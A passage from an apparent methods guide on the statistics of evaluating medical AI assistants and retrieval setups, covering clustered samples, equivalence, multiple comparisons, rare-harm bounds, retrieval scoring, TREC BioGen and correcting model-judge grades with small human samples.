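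Vollmer and colleagues spread their effort much more widely, collecting 150 answers per assistant by asking 50 questions three times each. They had calculated beforehand that they needed 108 independent answers per assistant, and they counted all 150 toward that number. But repeated answers to the same question tend to get similar scores. Differences between questions account for 71 percent of the variation in scores, and if repeated answers share at least that much, the 150 are worth at most 150/(1 + 2 × 0.71), or about 62 independent answers. Asking every assistant the same questions made up for much of this loss. In a model that allows for the clustering, an assistant with access to the guideline still beat the average of the other five by 0.97 points (0.80 to 1.14), a gap large enough to be clear despite the flawed plan.

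Their smaller gaps were less certain. In a second experiment they compared five models with and without the guideline. The experts could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5 percent of the time, so the researchers relied partly on a language model to score accuracy. The guideline improved GPT-5's score by 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) and DeepSeek's by 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72). When they repeated the test on 25 new questions from the same guideline, GPT-5 gained 0.64 and DeepSeek gained 1.24 (0.81 to 1.67). DeepSeek's two intervals don't overlap, so the two sets of questions evidently differed in kind, and no interval from the first set could have shown that.

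### Reading a result that is not significant

In the third study, published in *BMJ Open* in 2026, Tiller and colleagues audited five public chatbots. They gave each one 50 prompts on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each field rated the answers. The experts judged 49.6 percent problematic. The chatbots did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.566).

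This test is too small to show that all five chatbots are equally bad. With 50 answers per chatbot and a failure rate near one half, the difference between two chatbots has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10. The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 28 percentage points. If one chatbot gave problematic answers 40 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a test of this size would miss the difference about half the time. Comparing the two prompt by prompt would help somewhat if the chatbots tend to fail on the same prompts.

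To show that two configurations are about equal, a team has to choose in advance the largest difference it would ignore, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.15, the team needs about 170 claims to have a good chance of showing that A and B are equivalent, which is more than it needs to detect a difference of 0.15.

Few health studies set such a margin. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between their assistant and one of the physicians (−0.07, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.22), and they warn against reading this as equivalence. Vollmer and colleagues found that their openly published retrieval system, running on GPT-5, scored 0.10 lower than a commercial version (−0.41 to 0.21). They acknowledge that they set no margin and can't exclude a modest difference, yet they describe the commercial result as reproducible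 without the vendor's software. Retrieval had improved GPT-5's score by only 0.30, so the interval includes differences larger than the entire benefit of retrieval.

The team's own interval, from −0.13 to 0.73, is also no reason to keep A. With this interval, B is unlikely to be worse than A by more than 0.13. If the team had decided beforehand to ship B as long as it was at most 0.15 worse, B would pass. With equal costs and no sign of harm, B is the better bet, although the team can't honestly tell users that B has been shown to be better.

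### Choosing the best of many configurations

Developers usually compare more than two configurations. Suppose the team tries eight, all equally good, on its ten claims. Each configuration's average has a standard error of about 0.13 once the claims' shared difficulty is removed. By luck alone, the best of the eight will on average score 1.4 standard errors, or 0.19 points, above the group mean. The best and worst will typically differ by 0.38 points, more than the gap between A and B. If the team reports the winner's score from the same test, its apparent advantage will be mostly luck.

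Eight configurations form 28 pairs. Even if all eight are equal, at least one pair will reach p < 0.05 about half the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Vollmer and colleagues compared six assistants in 15 pairs and therefore required p < 0.0033. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/28, the next against 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant, which suits a first screening. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used it for their 40 comparisons. It reduces false findings caused by chance variation in the ratings, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative patient.

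A multiple-comparison correction works only if it counts every comparison the team made. *evalci* (2026) describes software that runs all pairwise comparisons and corrects for all of them, so users can't correct only for the few they want to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the usual two-model methods to several models that answer the same clustered questions.

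In the *BMJ Open* audit, Tiller and colleagues report that Grok gave significantly more "highly problematic" answers than chance would predict (p = 0.038). BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* puts the number at 29 of Grok's 50 answers. That can't be right, because the abstract's percentages imply 49 such answers across all five chatbots, or about 10 each if split evenly, and its test statistic for Grok corresponds to about 15. The 29 may be the total of Grok's "somewhat" and "highly" problematic answers. With five chatbots tested, there is a roughly 18 percent chance that at least one would reach p = 0.038 by luck. Grok may well be worse than the others, but the audit is weak evidence of it.

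With a correction for all 28 pairs, the team would need about 68 claims to detect a difference of 0.30, twice as many as for a single planned comparison. It would be cheaper to screen the eight configurations on one set of claims, then test the winner against the current version on a new set. The second test needs no correction because it is a single comparison, and any advantage the winner had by chance in the first set won't carry over.

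### Rare harm

Averages are a poor guide to harm, since a dangerous answer may turn up once in a hundred. Suppose clinicians read B's answers to all ten claims and find none harmful. If B's true rate of harmful answers were 26 percent, it would still get through ten claims cleanly about 5 percent of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The upper limit of a 95 percent bound after n clean answers is

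upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Answers, none harmful | Harm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 answers, dividing 3 by the number of answers is close enough.

Published studies often report a zero without giving such a limit. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of advice about a wrist injury, the researchers judged none of 44 answers potentially harmful. Each of the four chatbots supplied only 11 answers, so any one chatbot's rate could be as high as 24 percent. The researchers in the vitamin D study say their 44 questions were poorly suited to detecting small differences in safety when unsafe answers are uncommon.

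The limit also covers only harm that raters notice. If a clinician notices only one missing warning in three, as in the earlier example, finding none in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 9 percent.

Comparing two configurations on rare harm is even harder, because the team would need about 2,300 answers from each to tell a rate of 2 percent from a rate of 1 percent. A small team can't rate that many by hand, so it has to look for harm where it is most likely, in claims about pregnancy, drug interactions or children's doses. Tiller and colleagues wrote prompts intended to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and they caution that this may have overstated how often problems occur in ordinary use. Such a test gives a poor estimate of the rate, but it finds dangerous answers that the team can fix. One answer telling a woman in week 30 of pregnancy that ibuprofen is safe is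 enough reason to hold B back, whatever its average.

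## What a few retrieved documents can and cannot show

The team compared A and B by averaging the grades of the top three documents for each claim. Search researchers score short lists in several other ways, and the choice of score affects how large B's lead looks.

### Four ways to score three documents

Suppose configuration A fetches these documents for the ibuprofen claim, in this order. An expert has listed four facts that a good answer needs.

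| Position | Document | Grade | Essential facts it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review of painkillers in pregnancy | 2 | Avoid ibuprofen from about week 20; paracetamol is the usual first choice |
| 2 | Trial of ibuprofen for knee arthritis | 0 | None |
| 3 | Study of newborns whose mothers took ibuprofen | 1 | Ibuprofen can harm the baby's kidneys |

No document supports the fourth fact, that a woman should ask a doctor or midwife before taking ibuprofen earlier in pregnancy.

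Precision at k is the share of the top k documents that are relevant. A's precision at 3 is 0.67 if grades of 1 and 2 both count as relevant, and 0.33 if only a 2 counts.

The miss rate is the share of claims for which none of the top k documents is relevant. A found at least one relevant document for this claim, so the claim is not a miss. If three of the ten claims had no relevant document in the top k, the miss rate would be 0.30.

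Coverage is the share of essential facts that at least one document supports, which is 3/4 here. If the third document had been another review with the same two facts as the first, precision would be no lower, but coverage would drop to 2/4.

On nDCG, the discounted-gain score described earlier, this list gets 2.5 out of a possible 3.76, or 0.66. In reverse order, the same three documents would score 0.53, with no change in precision. Order matters to a person who reads from the top down, but probably less to a model that receives all three documents at once. The possible total also depends on what else the raters have graded, and 3.76 assumes that they found better documents elsewhere. If they had graded only A's three, the possible total would be 2.63 and the same list would score 0.95.

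### How coarse the scores are

Precision at 3 can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If a rater changes their judgment of whether one document is relevant, the claim's precision changes by 0.33 and the average over ten claims changes by 0.033.

In the team's test, B looks slightly better or much better than A depending on whether a grade of 1 counts as relevant. If it does, precision at 3, averaged over the two raters, is 0.83 for A and 0.92 for B, a difference of two and a half documents out of thirty. If only a 2 counts, the figures are 0.53 and 0.75, a difference of six and a half documents.

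The team's 60 documents were all different, but configurations that differ only in the search query will often retrieve some of the same ones. If A and B share two of their three documents for a claim, their average grades for that claim can differ by at most 0.67, even if B's third document is perfect and A's is useless. If this happened on all ten claims, the raters would grade 40 different documents, and only 20 of them would affect the comparison.

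Carterette and Allan (2005), in *Incremental Test Collections*, used this fact to save judging time. Their method sends raters the documents whose grades could most change the gap between two systems, such as one that the first system ranks at the top and the second doesn't return at all. They tested it on pairs of TREC systems that had each searched for documents on about fifty questions. With 59 judgments, just over one per question, the method found 82 percent of the significant differences between systems. When it reported a difference, it named the right winner 93 percent of the time. When there was no significant difference, it still reported a difference about 15 percent of the time. Many TREC systems are far apart in quality, so comparing two similar configurations would take more judgments.

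### Documents nobody fetched or rated

Recall is the share of a collection's relevant documents that a system finds. The team can't calculate it, because nobody knows how many of PubMed's millions of abstracts are relevant to ibuprofen in pregnancy. If there were 40, a list of three could have a recall of at most 7.5 percent.

TREC's organisers estimate recall from pools of judged documents, but even this takes a lot of work. For the sixth contest, assessors made 72,270 judgments, covering 0.26 percent of the possible pairs of question and document. Carterette and Allan calculate that this many judgments would take 25 days of round-the-clock work at 30 seconds each. The team's pool is only the six documents per claim that A and B fetched. Recall within that pool adds no information beyond precision for comparing A and B, because both lists have three documents and the one with higher precision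 always has higher recall.

Searching for a document that is known to exist can show what a short list misses. Hughes and Song (2024), in *Identifying and Aligning Medical Claims Made on Social Media with Medical Evidence*, had a language model write health claims from the details of real trials, and then searched for the abstract behind each claim. Their best system appears to have found the right abstract in the top five results for 15 percent of claims, and in the top 100 for 37 percent. The table is headed "Precision", but its figures rise with the length of the list, as the share of claims matched to the right abstract would. Some of the claims were too vague to identify one trial, so a search for real claims might do better.

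Short lists can also leave out evidence against a claim. A claim and its denial use nearly the same words, so a search by similarity can't easily pick out the texts that contradict the claim. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, tested several search methods on scientific claims with known supporting and contradicting abstracts. They scored each method by one divided by the position of the first correct abstract, so a method that always ranks a correct abstract first scores 1. An elaborate search by meaning scored 0.023 at finding contradictions. They switched to a search that matches words and went through the top 1,000 abstracts to find contradictions, compared with 100 to find supporting evidence. Someone who reads only the top three would probably miss the contradicting ones.

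A new configuration makes the problem of unrated documents worse. Suppose the team adds configuration C, which shares one document per claim with A or B and fetches two new ones. If the team counts unrated documents as not relevant, C's precision at 3 can't exceed 0.33, however good its new documents are. If the team leaves them out, it scores C only on the shared documents. The fair solution is to rate the 20 new documents, which takes each rater about 24 minutes. The raters should also regrade a few old documents without knowing which ones are old, since their standards may have shifted.

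### Sixteen passages for each of 200 questions

Kim and colleagues' study of 200 questions provides the clearest evidence of what medical searches return. Half were questions patients had asked doctors online, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nine medical students checked the top 16 passages for each question against its list of essential facts, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one fact.

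| | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 16 passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential facts that the passages covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

The questions had nearly ten essential facts each on average, which is far more than three passages could usually cover.

Suppose Kim and colleagues had looked at only three passages per question. If each passage independently had a 21.8 percent chance of being relevant, all three would be irrelevant for about 48 percent of the questions (0.782³).

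The passages were not independent, though. The same calculation for 16 passages predicts that only 2 percent of questions would have no relevant passage, and the true figure was 31 percent. The search did well on some questions and failed completely on others. If it had no chance on 31 percent of the questions and found relevant passages at a rate of 31.6 percent on the rest, three passages would all be irrelevant for

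0.31 + 0.69 × 0.684³ = 0.53

of the questions. The first three passages are usually better than the next thirteen, which lowers this figure, but it can't be below 31 percent. A rater who saw three irrelevant passages couldn't tell whether the search had failed or the right passage was in fourth place.

Ten claims would also give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the true rate were 48 percent, the team could find anywhere from two to eight claims without a relevant document.

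The team's own documents scored much higher, with 50 of A's 60 ratings at 1 or above, but the team's raters used a looser definition of relevance.

Kim and colleagues had a different annotator repeat a random sample of the judgments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.757 (95 percent interval 0.638 to 0.852) for whether a passage supported a fact, and 0.512 (0.372 to 0.636) for whether a statement in an answer was factual. The students checked passages against a written list of facts, while the nine residents and fellows who judged factuality also had to rely on established medical knowledge. Most statements were factual, which also lowers alpha.

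The answers were slightly worse when the models had the passages. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual errors | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were factual | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every essential fact | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Essential facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |

Most of these changes are small, and the largest one for whole answers is 12 answers out of 200. But all eight are negative, so the passages didn't improve the answers on average.

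### Fifteen claims and one doctor

Two years earlier, Hughes and Song ran a test closer in size to the team's. They took 15 real health claims from Reddit, fetched five abstracts for each, and had one general practitioner grade them.

| Grade | Top abstract for each claim | All five abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant | 0 | 3 |
| Relevant | 3 | 13 |
| Somewhat relevant | 5 | 23 |
| Irrelevant | 7 | 36 |
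| Total | 15 | 75 |

Hughes and Song also label this table "Precision@k", although it contains counts. Dividing the counts by 75 gives a precision at 5 of 0.21 if only the top two grades are treated as relevant, and 0.52 if "somewhat relevant" is included.

The researchers conclude that relevant abstracts always outnumbered irrelevant ones, but the margin was only 39 to 36 across all five abstracts per claim and 8 to 7 among the top-ranked abstracts. Changing two grades would reverse the first result, and changing one would reverse the second. The researchers also report that almost every claim had at least one relevant abstract among its five. Only 16 abstracts got one of the top two grades, so either those were spread almost perfectly evenly over the 15 claims or the researchers also counted "somewhat relevant" abstracts as relevant.

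A second doctor would probably have disagreed most about which documents were "somewhat relevant". Precision is 0.52 if those documents count as relevant and 0.21 if they don't. The study shows that the search often returned something useful, but it can't show how often to within ten percentage points.

### How TREC BioGen managed with 244 judgments

The organisers of a TREC contest on biomedical questions faced the same shortage of ratings. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks for which 15 teams submitted 87 sets of results, called runs. All runs drew on 26.8 million PubMed abstracts.

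In the first task, systems received 194 sentences from answers to 40 questions. For each sentence, they could cite up to three new abstracts that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. The experts couldn't check every citation, so the organisers selected ten questions and one run from each team, plus their own baseline run. They pooled the citations, favouring abstracts that several runs had cited but including at least one from each run for each sentence. The experts then judged 244 abstracts.

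With about five sentences per question, this comes to roughly five judged abstracts per sentence, out of as many as 48 that the eight runs could have cited. A system that found good but unusual abstracts was less likely to have them judged.

The experts labelled each abstract as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. Unlike these labels, the team's scale doesn't record whether a document supports or contradicts a claim. For a false claim such as "Ibuprofen is a safe painkiller all through pregnancy", the most useful document contradicts it, but a grade of 2 doesn't show that.

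Because so many citations were unjudged, the organisers used "soft recall". For each sentence, a run scores 1 if at least one of its citations is among the abstracts the experts judged correct, and 0 otherwise. The average over sentences is one minus the miss rate for three documents. Soft recall doesn't penalise a run for missing other good abstracts, and it gives the same score for one correct citation as for three.

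Strict and relaxed precision treat unjudged citations differently. In the formulas Gupta and colleagues print, strict precision divides by every abstract the run cited, while relaxed precision divides only by those the experts judged. Relaxed precision also counts partial support. If a run cites three abstracts for a sentence, and the experts judge only one and find that it supports the sentence, strict precision is 0.33 and relaxed precision is 1.00.

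The best two runs reached a relaxed precision of 68 percent for supporting evidence, compared with 55 percent for the baseline. Contradictions were much harder to find. The organisers' baseline did best, with a precision of 8 percent and a soft recall of 10 percent. On ten questions, a run could reach 10 percent by succeeding on one and failing on the other nine. Some of the low scores may come from the pool, because no run can score on a sentence for which the experts found no contradicting abstract.

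Gupta and colleagues don't report how closely the experts agreed. The pool is so small that a few changed labels could noticeably alter the scores, as they could in Hughes and Song's test.

In the second task, systems wrote answers of up to 250 words to 30 questions from the public, with up to three citations per sentence. The organisers chose 30 runs for expert assessment, but the experts fully assessed only 17. In those runs, 50 to 97 percent of the cited documents were relevant. The answers cited only 2 to 14 percent of the relevant documents in the pool, as expected, since a 250-word answer can cite only a fraction of the pool.

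### Whether relevant documents lead to better answers

The team rated documents because it expects better documents to produce better answers. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the utility of retrieved documents as how much they improve the answer over the one the model writes without them. A relevant document has no utility if the model would give the same facts without it.

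Kim and colleagues came close to measuring this by counting the essential facts each model included with and without the passages. They sorted the facts by whether the search had found a supporting passage and whether the model had cited it.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o: without → with passages | Llama-3.1-8B: without → with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
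| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When given passages, models included more of the facts whose sources they cited and fewer of the others, which they had often mentioned without passages. A poor search can therefore make an answer less complete than no search. Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the facts. A model usually cites a source for a fact it includes, so the top row would show some gain even if the passages had no effect.

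They then tried to improve the search by rewriting the query and filtering out irrelevant passages. On a sample of published clinical cases, the share of relevant passages in Llama's top eight rose from 41.7 to 53.7 percent, but the number of cases with no relevant passage also rose, from five to six. The share of factual statements in its answers rose by only 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from −1.0 to 8.5. The comparison used 27 cases for the passages and 45 for the answers, too few to rule out either no gain or a fairly large one.

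Larger, computer-scored tests gave a clearer result. Across nine models and 2,374 exam questions, the improved search beat the ordinary one by 0.4 to 4.5 points. But GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest models, did best with no passages. Its score fell by 2.6 points with the ordinary search and 1.0 with the improved search. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge, and documents should help more with questions about recent guidelines or a hospital's own rules, which the model can't have learned.

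Tests outside medicine also suggest that relevance matters but explains only part of an answer's quality. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), filtering documents by a single relevance judgment improved answers for most of the models and question sets. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the share of needed documents in the top five explained only 8.5 percent of the variation in answer quality. Also accounting for whether the answer's text reached the model raised this to 25.7 percent. Even when the search had found every needed paragraph, trimming the text to fit a length limit removed the answer 27 percent of the time. The team's raters should therefore grade the text that the model receives, which may be shorter than the abstract.

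The BioGen results allow a rough check on health questions. Across the 17 fully assessed runs, the share of cited documents that were relevant had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of answer sentences that experts judged necessary. Without one run, which had the lowest share of relevant documents (50 percent) but the second-highest share of necessary sentences, the correlation would be 0.36. The share of relevant documents was more strongly correlated (0.49) with how much of the needed content the answers included. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that missing evidence is associated with missing facts. However, with only 17 runs, the 95 percent interval for the 0.49 correlation is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.79.

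The evidence supports using document ratings to find out why an answer lacks a fact, but not using them alone to choose a configuration. Fetching and grading more documents would make the estimate of B's lead more precise, as the variance formula showed, but wouldn't reveal whether B's answers are better. The team could have its raters grade answers to the same ten claims from A, from B and from the same model with no documents, or 30 answers in all. If all three sets were about equally good, the model may already contain the information in the documents, and B's better search may not be worth its cost. If A's and B's answers were both worse than those without documents, the team should fix the search before comparing A and B further.

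## Whether model judges can stretch a small human sample

Testing A and B on 200 claims would take each of the team's raters about 24 hours. A language model could grade the same 1,200 documents in minutes for very little money. Developers call a model used this way a model judge, and hope it can turn a small human test into a large one.

A model judge tends to err in one direction. If it prefers long texts, for example, extra grades only narrow the interval around a wrong number. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists documented preferences for longer answers, confident answers and the judge's own writing.

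Suppose the team collects 200 claims from users' messages, and a model judge grades every document that A and B fetch for them. B leads by 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.38 to 0.54. Even with an interval this narrow, the grades can't show how much of the lead comes from bias in the model's grading.

Researchers usually justify a model judge by its agreement with people, as OpenAI did for HealthBench's grader. Arawjo used 860 essays by students learning English to show why agreement isn't enough. Trained raters had scored the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). On 30 random essays per topic, the average scores of six language models agreed with the raters' scores at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". But a test on the models' scores alone found a significant difference between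 topics (p = 0.0002).

Better agreement doesn't always lower this risk. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges on graded scales, false findings were most common when quadratic kappa or the ICC was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate fell to the expected 5 percent only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives narrow intervals, so even a slight bias toward one configuration produces a statistically significant difference.

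### Correcting the model with a few human grades

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small human sample to measure the model's error and subtract it. The team would follow four steps:

1. The model grades all N claims.
2. The team draws n of those claims at random, and people grade them too.
3. On the n claims with both kinds of grade, the team averages the human result minus the model's result.
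4. The team adds that average to the model's average over all N claims.

As a formula:

estimate = (model's average on all N claims) + (average of human − model on the n claims)

Suppose the team's ten claims were drawn at random from the 200. The table gives B's lead on each claim, in sixths of a point as before.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
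| Raters | 5 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 7 | −3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Raters minus model | −1 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −5 | −2 | −0.20 |

The model favours B by 0.20 more than the raters do, so the corrected lead is 0.46 − 0.20 = 0.26.

The same sum can start from the raters' figure: 0.30 + (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.26. The model's grades favoured B slightly more on the ten claims than on the others, so the correction lowers the raters' average. Any overall bias towards B in the model's grades cancels out, because it affects both 0.46 and 0.50.

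The variance of the corrected estimate is

S²/N + D² × (1/n − 1/N)

Here S is the standard deviation of the raters' gaps from claim to claim (0.60), and D is the standard deviation of the differences in the bottom row (0.43). The first term is the variance the team would have if people had graded all 200 claims. The second is the variance added because people graded only ten. Together they give a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the raters' grades alone, so the estimate is about as precise as if people had graded 19 claims with no help from the model. The interval runs from −0.05 to 0.57, which includes zero, so the team still can't say that B is better.

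The second term hardly depends on N. If the model graded 20,000 claims instead of 200, the standard error would only fall from 0.139 to 0.136.

Ten claims are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a real test. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human-graded items, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per configuration. People must grade both configurations' documents for every sampled claim. The team also has to use other claims to adjust the judge's instructions, since a judge tuned on the ten would look more accurate than it is.

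When Arawjo corrected the essay scores with the 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random draws of those essays, the corrected test found a difference 5 percent of the time, the rate expected of a sound test when there is no difference.

The correction can also reveal an improvement that the model missed. In another of Arawjo's examples, built from synthetic data, a plainer writing style improved answers by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge preferred longer answers and scored the plain ones 0.08 points lower. With 15 human-graded items per style, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). A judge could similarly miss an improvement when developers shorten a health assistant's answers to make them easier to follow.

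### How many human grades to keep

Researchers usually compare the model judge with people on a small sample and, if agreement is acceptable, discard the human grades. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim (2026) proposes keeping those grades and calculating in advance how many to collect. Kim treats the test as two-stage sampling, in which the model grades every item and people grade a subset. Because the researcher sets each item's chance of being graded by people, the estimate corrected with the human grades stays valid even if the model predicts those grades badly.

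Let n* be the number of items people would have to grade without a model, and R² the squared correlation between human and model grades. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of items that people still have to grade:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, people have to grade 65 items when the model grades 2,000, and 93 when it grades 400. However many items the model grades, people need to grade at least n* × (1 − R²), here 60. A weak judge saves people almost no grading. When n* is 100 and R² is 0.1, doubling the number of items the model grades from 200 to 400 saves the raters three items.

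The team needed about 34 claims to detect a lead of 0.30. In the table above, R² is 0.54, so with 200 model-graded claims the raters would need to grade only 18. But that R² comes from ten claims, too few for a good estimate, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. If R² were 0.04, the raters would need to grade 33 claims. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R², because overestimating it makes the test too small.

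Arawjo uses an equivalent formula to express the gain as an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 − R² × (1 − n/N))

The table shows what 30 human-graded items would be worth.

| R² | Model grades 300 items | Model grades 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 144 |

Arawjo advises using a judge only if R² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6. In simulations at that level, the gain was about what the formula predicts. Arawjo considers a judge with an R² below 0.2 too poor to use, since the gain in the worst simulated case was only 6 percent.

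A weak judge can make the estimate worse. If human and model grades vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5 (an R² of 0.25), the differences between them vary more than the human grades do. Newer versions of the method therefore multiply the model's grades by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, estimated from the items graded by both humans and the model. If the judge is useless, the weight is near 0 and the result is close to the human average. With few human grades, the weight is uncertain, which is one reason for Arawjo's minimum.

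A judge may also be good at one kind of grading and bad at another. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which the weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. People's time is better spent where the model predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the model grades 1,000 items, with an R² of 0.8 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan has people grade 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, grading equal numbers from each half would take 101, so the reduction is small, and the largest in Kim's comparisons is 13 percent.

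The method works poorly when harm is rare. If the raters and the model call all 30 answers that both graded harmless, every human-minus-model difference is zero and the formula makes no allowance for model error, although the model could still be missing harm in up to about 10 percent of answers. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per configuration on which the model is wrong, once in each direction, so that the calculation allows for some error.

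Both methods also assume the human grades are correct. If the raters grade patient leaflets too generously, the correction moves the model's average towards those inflated grades.

### Letting a model stand in for a rater

Researchers can also test whether a model could replace one member of a rating panel. In the Alternative Annotator Test (Calderon et al., 2025), they leave out each human rater in turn and check whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater did. In the Statistical Turing Test (He et al., 2025), they check whether the panel's agreement stays the same when the model replaces one person. Both tests require the same people to grade every item, which large rating projects often can't arrange.

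*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. The test needs at least three human grades per item, from any raters. It draws items at random with repeats allowed, picks three human grades for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three grades with the model's and calculates alpha again. This is repeated many times, and the model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

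The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If three clinicians reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the panel with the model must have an alpha of at least 0.56.

Omar and colleagues advise using about 100 items or more. In their simulations, a model that made fewer errors than the human raters passed 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 98 percent of the time with 200. Models that made more errors than the human raters passed less than 5 percent of the time at every sample size tested. The team has 60 documents and two raters, so it would need more documents and a third rater. The documents should also come from many claims, because the test assumes they are independent.

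On 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed 71 of 201 tests, or 35 percent. The figure rises to 47 percent if each model is scored on its best prompt, but choosing that prompt afterwards makes a lucky pass more likely. The outcome depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others, so a pass on one kind of question is weak evidence of a pass on another.

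How much a pass means depends on how well the human raters agree. Omar and colleagues found that a model grading at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when it is at least 0.2. The test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters. It can also miss a model's disagreement with one group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the raters pooled, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups. A team with both clinicians and patients on its panel should therefore test the model against each group separately.

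A model that passes the test can still be slightly biased towards B, because the test measures agreement over all the documents together and allows a small loss. A pass would justify using the model as one member of a panel, but the team would still have to correct the model's 0.46 lead for B.

### Evidence from health and search

Stanford researchers built MedHELM, a collection of tests for medical uses of language models. Twelve of MedHELM's 31 datasets call for free-text answers, according to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025). The researchers first scored these answers by their similarity to a reference answer. On 10 of the 12 datasets, the scores of the best and worst of six models differed by less than 0.07, and the researchers doubted that such scores could separate good models from poor ones.

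Bedi and colleagues then tried a jury of several language models in *MedHELM* (2025). The jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' average ICC with one another was 0.43. The jury seems to agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, but that is a low standard. Averaging several models removes some random error, which may explain the jury's slightly higher ICC. If 0.47 is close to the correlation between the jury and the clinicians, R² is about 0.22, barely above the level at which Arawjo would discard the judge.

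Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, tested automatic scores that compare an answer with a reference text, without a model judge. They collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patient questions about hospital stays, and three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers. The students' agreement on whether an answer addressed the question was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.35.

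The choice of reference text mattered most. When the reference was an answer written by a clinician, the best score ranked the systems much as the students did, with a tau of 0.56, though the two rankings still disagreed on the order of about 83 of the 378 pairs of systems. When the reference was the relevant sentences from the patient's notes, several scores tended to rank the systems in the opposite order from the students, with a tau as low as −0.43. The students had marked down answers that repeated the notes without answering the question, but such answers get high scores when they are compared with the notes. The scores based on the notes worked best for judging whether an answer used the evidence in the notes.

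For a rough ranking of systems, a hundred short answers from clinicians replaced 8,400 ratings. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest using such scores to screen systems quickly and having experts review only the doubtful or risky answers.

The clearest comparison of model and human grades comes from search research. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that a group of models and the human assessors ranked search systems similarly, even though they often disagreed about individual documents. On a five-step relevance scale, the best model gave the same grade as the assessors 34 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Another entry matched them 32 percent of the time with a kappa of zero, which is no better than chance, so the best model's 34 percent is less informative than it looks.

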